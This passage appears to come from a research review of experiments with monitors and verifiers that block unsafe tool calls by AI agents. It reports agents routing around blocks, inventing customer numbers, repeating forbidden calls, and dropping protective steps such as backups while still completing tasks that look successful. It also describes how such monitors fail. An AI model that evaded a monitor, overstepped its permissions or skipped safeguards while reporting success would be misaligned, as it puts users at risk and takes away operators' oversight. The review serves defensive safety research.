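None of these experiments tested a silent no-op. The general refusal is the nearest comparison, and a silent no-op would presumably do worse, because the agent wouldn't even know its call had failed.

### Does blocking really leave fewer than 5% of tasks done?

A result from Sah and colleagues appears to contradict these gains. Dantas and colleagues report that the monitor in that study blocked 94% of unsafe actions in customer-service tasks, yet agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly in most settings. They attribute this to agents finding other unsafe routes. Sah and colleagues ran 2,970 simulated conversations on τ-bench with two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. In the monitored versions, the same model that acted as the agent also checked each call and could reject it and explain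 why.

| Model and tasks | Completed without verifier (safely) | Completed with verifier (safely) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% (0.0%) | 23.3% (0.0%) |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% (0.0%) | 21.5% (0.6%) |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% (0.7%) | 25.3% (4.7%) |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% (2.6%) | 5.5% (2.9%) |

Safe completion was already close to zero without the verifier, and blocking did not raise it much. The 94% interception rate, for GPT-OSS-20B on the shop tasks, was the highest. Most of the violations there involved customer or order numbers that the model had invented, and Sah and colleagues say that a text-only verifier has difficulty checking where a number came from. The monitor that Summers and colleagues built does check where numbers came from.

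Sah and colleagues also emphasise how rarely the agents recovered after a rejection. Across both models, however, runs with a rejection and no other error succeeded 18.7% of the time, compared with 21.3% for runs without any errors. Rejections alone therefore seem to have reduced success only slightly, and the models did poorly on the tasks even without errors. When a rejection and a tool error occurred in the same run, success fell to 7.7%.

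More attempts would not have helped. Over 95% of rejections were followed by a call the verifier accepted. In 28 runs the verifier rejected three calls in a row, for the same reason each time, and only one of those runs succeeded. After the third rejection, the system carried out the call anyway so that the conversation could continue. That is a poor default for a real shop, though it made little difference to these results. The verifier also doubled or nearly tripled the amount of text the models had to process, which Sah and colleagues call the "verifier tax".

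Dantas and colleagues give the finding their lowest certainty rating because it comes from one study that nobody has repeated. Kamath and colleagues got 75.2% on the same family of tasks with a much stronger model and exact checks. The two studies judged violations differently, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but a limit of 5% clearly isn't a general property of monitored agents. Dantas and colleagues also recommend enforcing safety over whole plans, much as Tsai and Hariri did for driving missions, and this recommendation is better supported.

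### Blocked agents keep trying

In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested whether agents propose fewer forbidden tool calls when a monitor refuses them. They ran 17,420 simulated interactions in fields such as medicine and finance, using six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. In some interactions a monitor blocked forbidden calls and returned a denial, while others had no monitor.

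The share of interactions with a forbidden attempt differed by at most 4.5 percentage points, which could be chance. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least 10 to 13 points. A more basic reason it found no effect is that an interaction counted as unsafe from its first forbidden attempt, and the model received no sign of the monitor until the monitor denied that attempt. A denial could therefore hardly have changed the score, even if it stopped every later attempt in the same conversation.

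So the experiment shows that a background monitor leaves a first attempt at a forbidden call as likely as before, and a first attempt can occur in every new conversation. It doesn't show that models ignore refusals. In the earlier harm formula, the share of unsafe commands p stays the same, so the operator can't switch the monitor off after a month without incidents. With neutral instructions, the monitor still reduced the share of interactions in which a forbidden call led to private data appearing in the model's answer, by 6 to 31 percentage points depending on the model.

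In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised a request as an attempt at manipulation but made the forbidden calls anyway, reasoning that the tools' access controls would check whether the user had permission. The monitor blocked the calls, which would otherwise have gone through.

### Detours after a failed step

When a step is refused or fails for another reason, the agent's next action may be less safe than its original plan. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Detour Is the Danger* with tasks that include a protective step, such as backing up a file before changing it or scanning a report before sending it. They made the protective service fail temporarily and recorded whether the agent went ahead without it.

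Across three kinds of task and seven models, agents dropped a protection after the failure in 41 of the 249 runs where the fault targeted the protective service, and in 9 of the 247 runs with random faults. In 39 of these 50 runs, the agent still completed the task, so an operator who measured only completion would have counted them as successes. The models differed widely. DeepSeek Flash kept the protection in all 36 of its targeted runs, while GPT-4.1 mini skipped it in 25 of 36 before any failure could affect its plan.

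In a follow-up experiment, agents received signed evidence that a protection was missing, but in 68 runs they still planned to continue without it.

Ma and colleagues' remedy, ARGUS, separates the protections from the agent's plan. Its rules specify what must be true before an action takes effect, whichever tools the agent uses. If the backup service fails, for example, the agent may use another method, but it must still copy the original file before changing it. The agent can submit a new plan, which ARGUS tries out on copies of the files, and ARGUS checks the conditions again immediately before each real action.

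They compared no defence, blocking with a general message, and blocking with recovery guidance in 864 runs with four models. All 97 losses of protection occurred in runs without a defence. For runs in which the protective service had failed, the next table gives the share that finished the task with all protections in place.

| Model | Blocking alone | Blocking with recovery guidance |
|---|---|---|
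| GPT-4o mini | 9 of 35 (26%) | 21 of 33 (64%) |
| DeepSeek Flash | 28 of 36 (78%) | 35 of 35 (100%) |

The other two models gained less, and one of them, DeepSeek V4 Pro, had finished nearly every task with blocking alone. The agents had the same tools in both setups and executed only 21 rehearsed plans in the whole experiment, so most of the benefit came from telling the agent which condition was unmet and how to meet it, as with the detailed refusals in the experiment by Summers and colleagues.

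The last check, just before the action, matters because permission can lapse while the agent is looking for an alternative. In scripted tests that included payments, ARGUS rejected all 112 operations that relied on outdated permission. A substitute refund needs the same check. The original credit card may have been the right choice when the monitor suggested it, but the customer could have closed the account by the time the agent pays.
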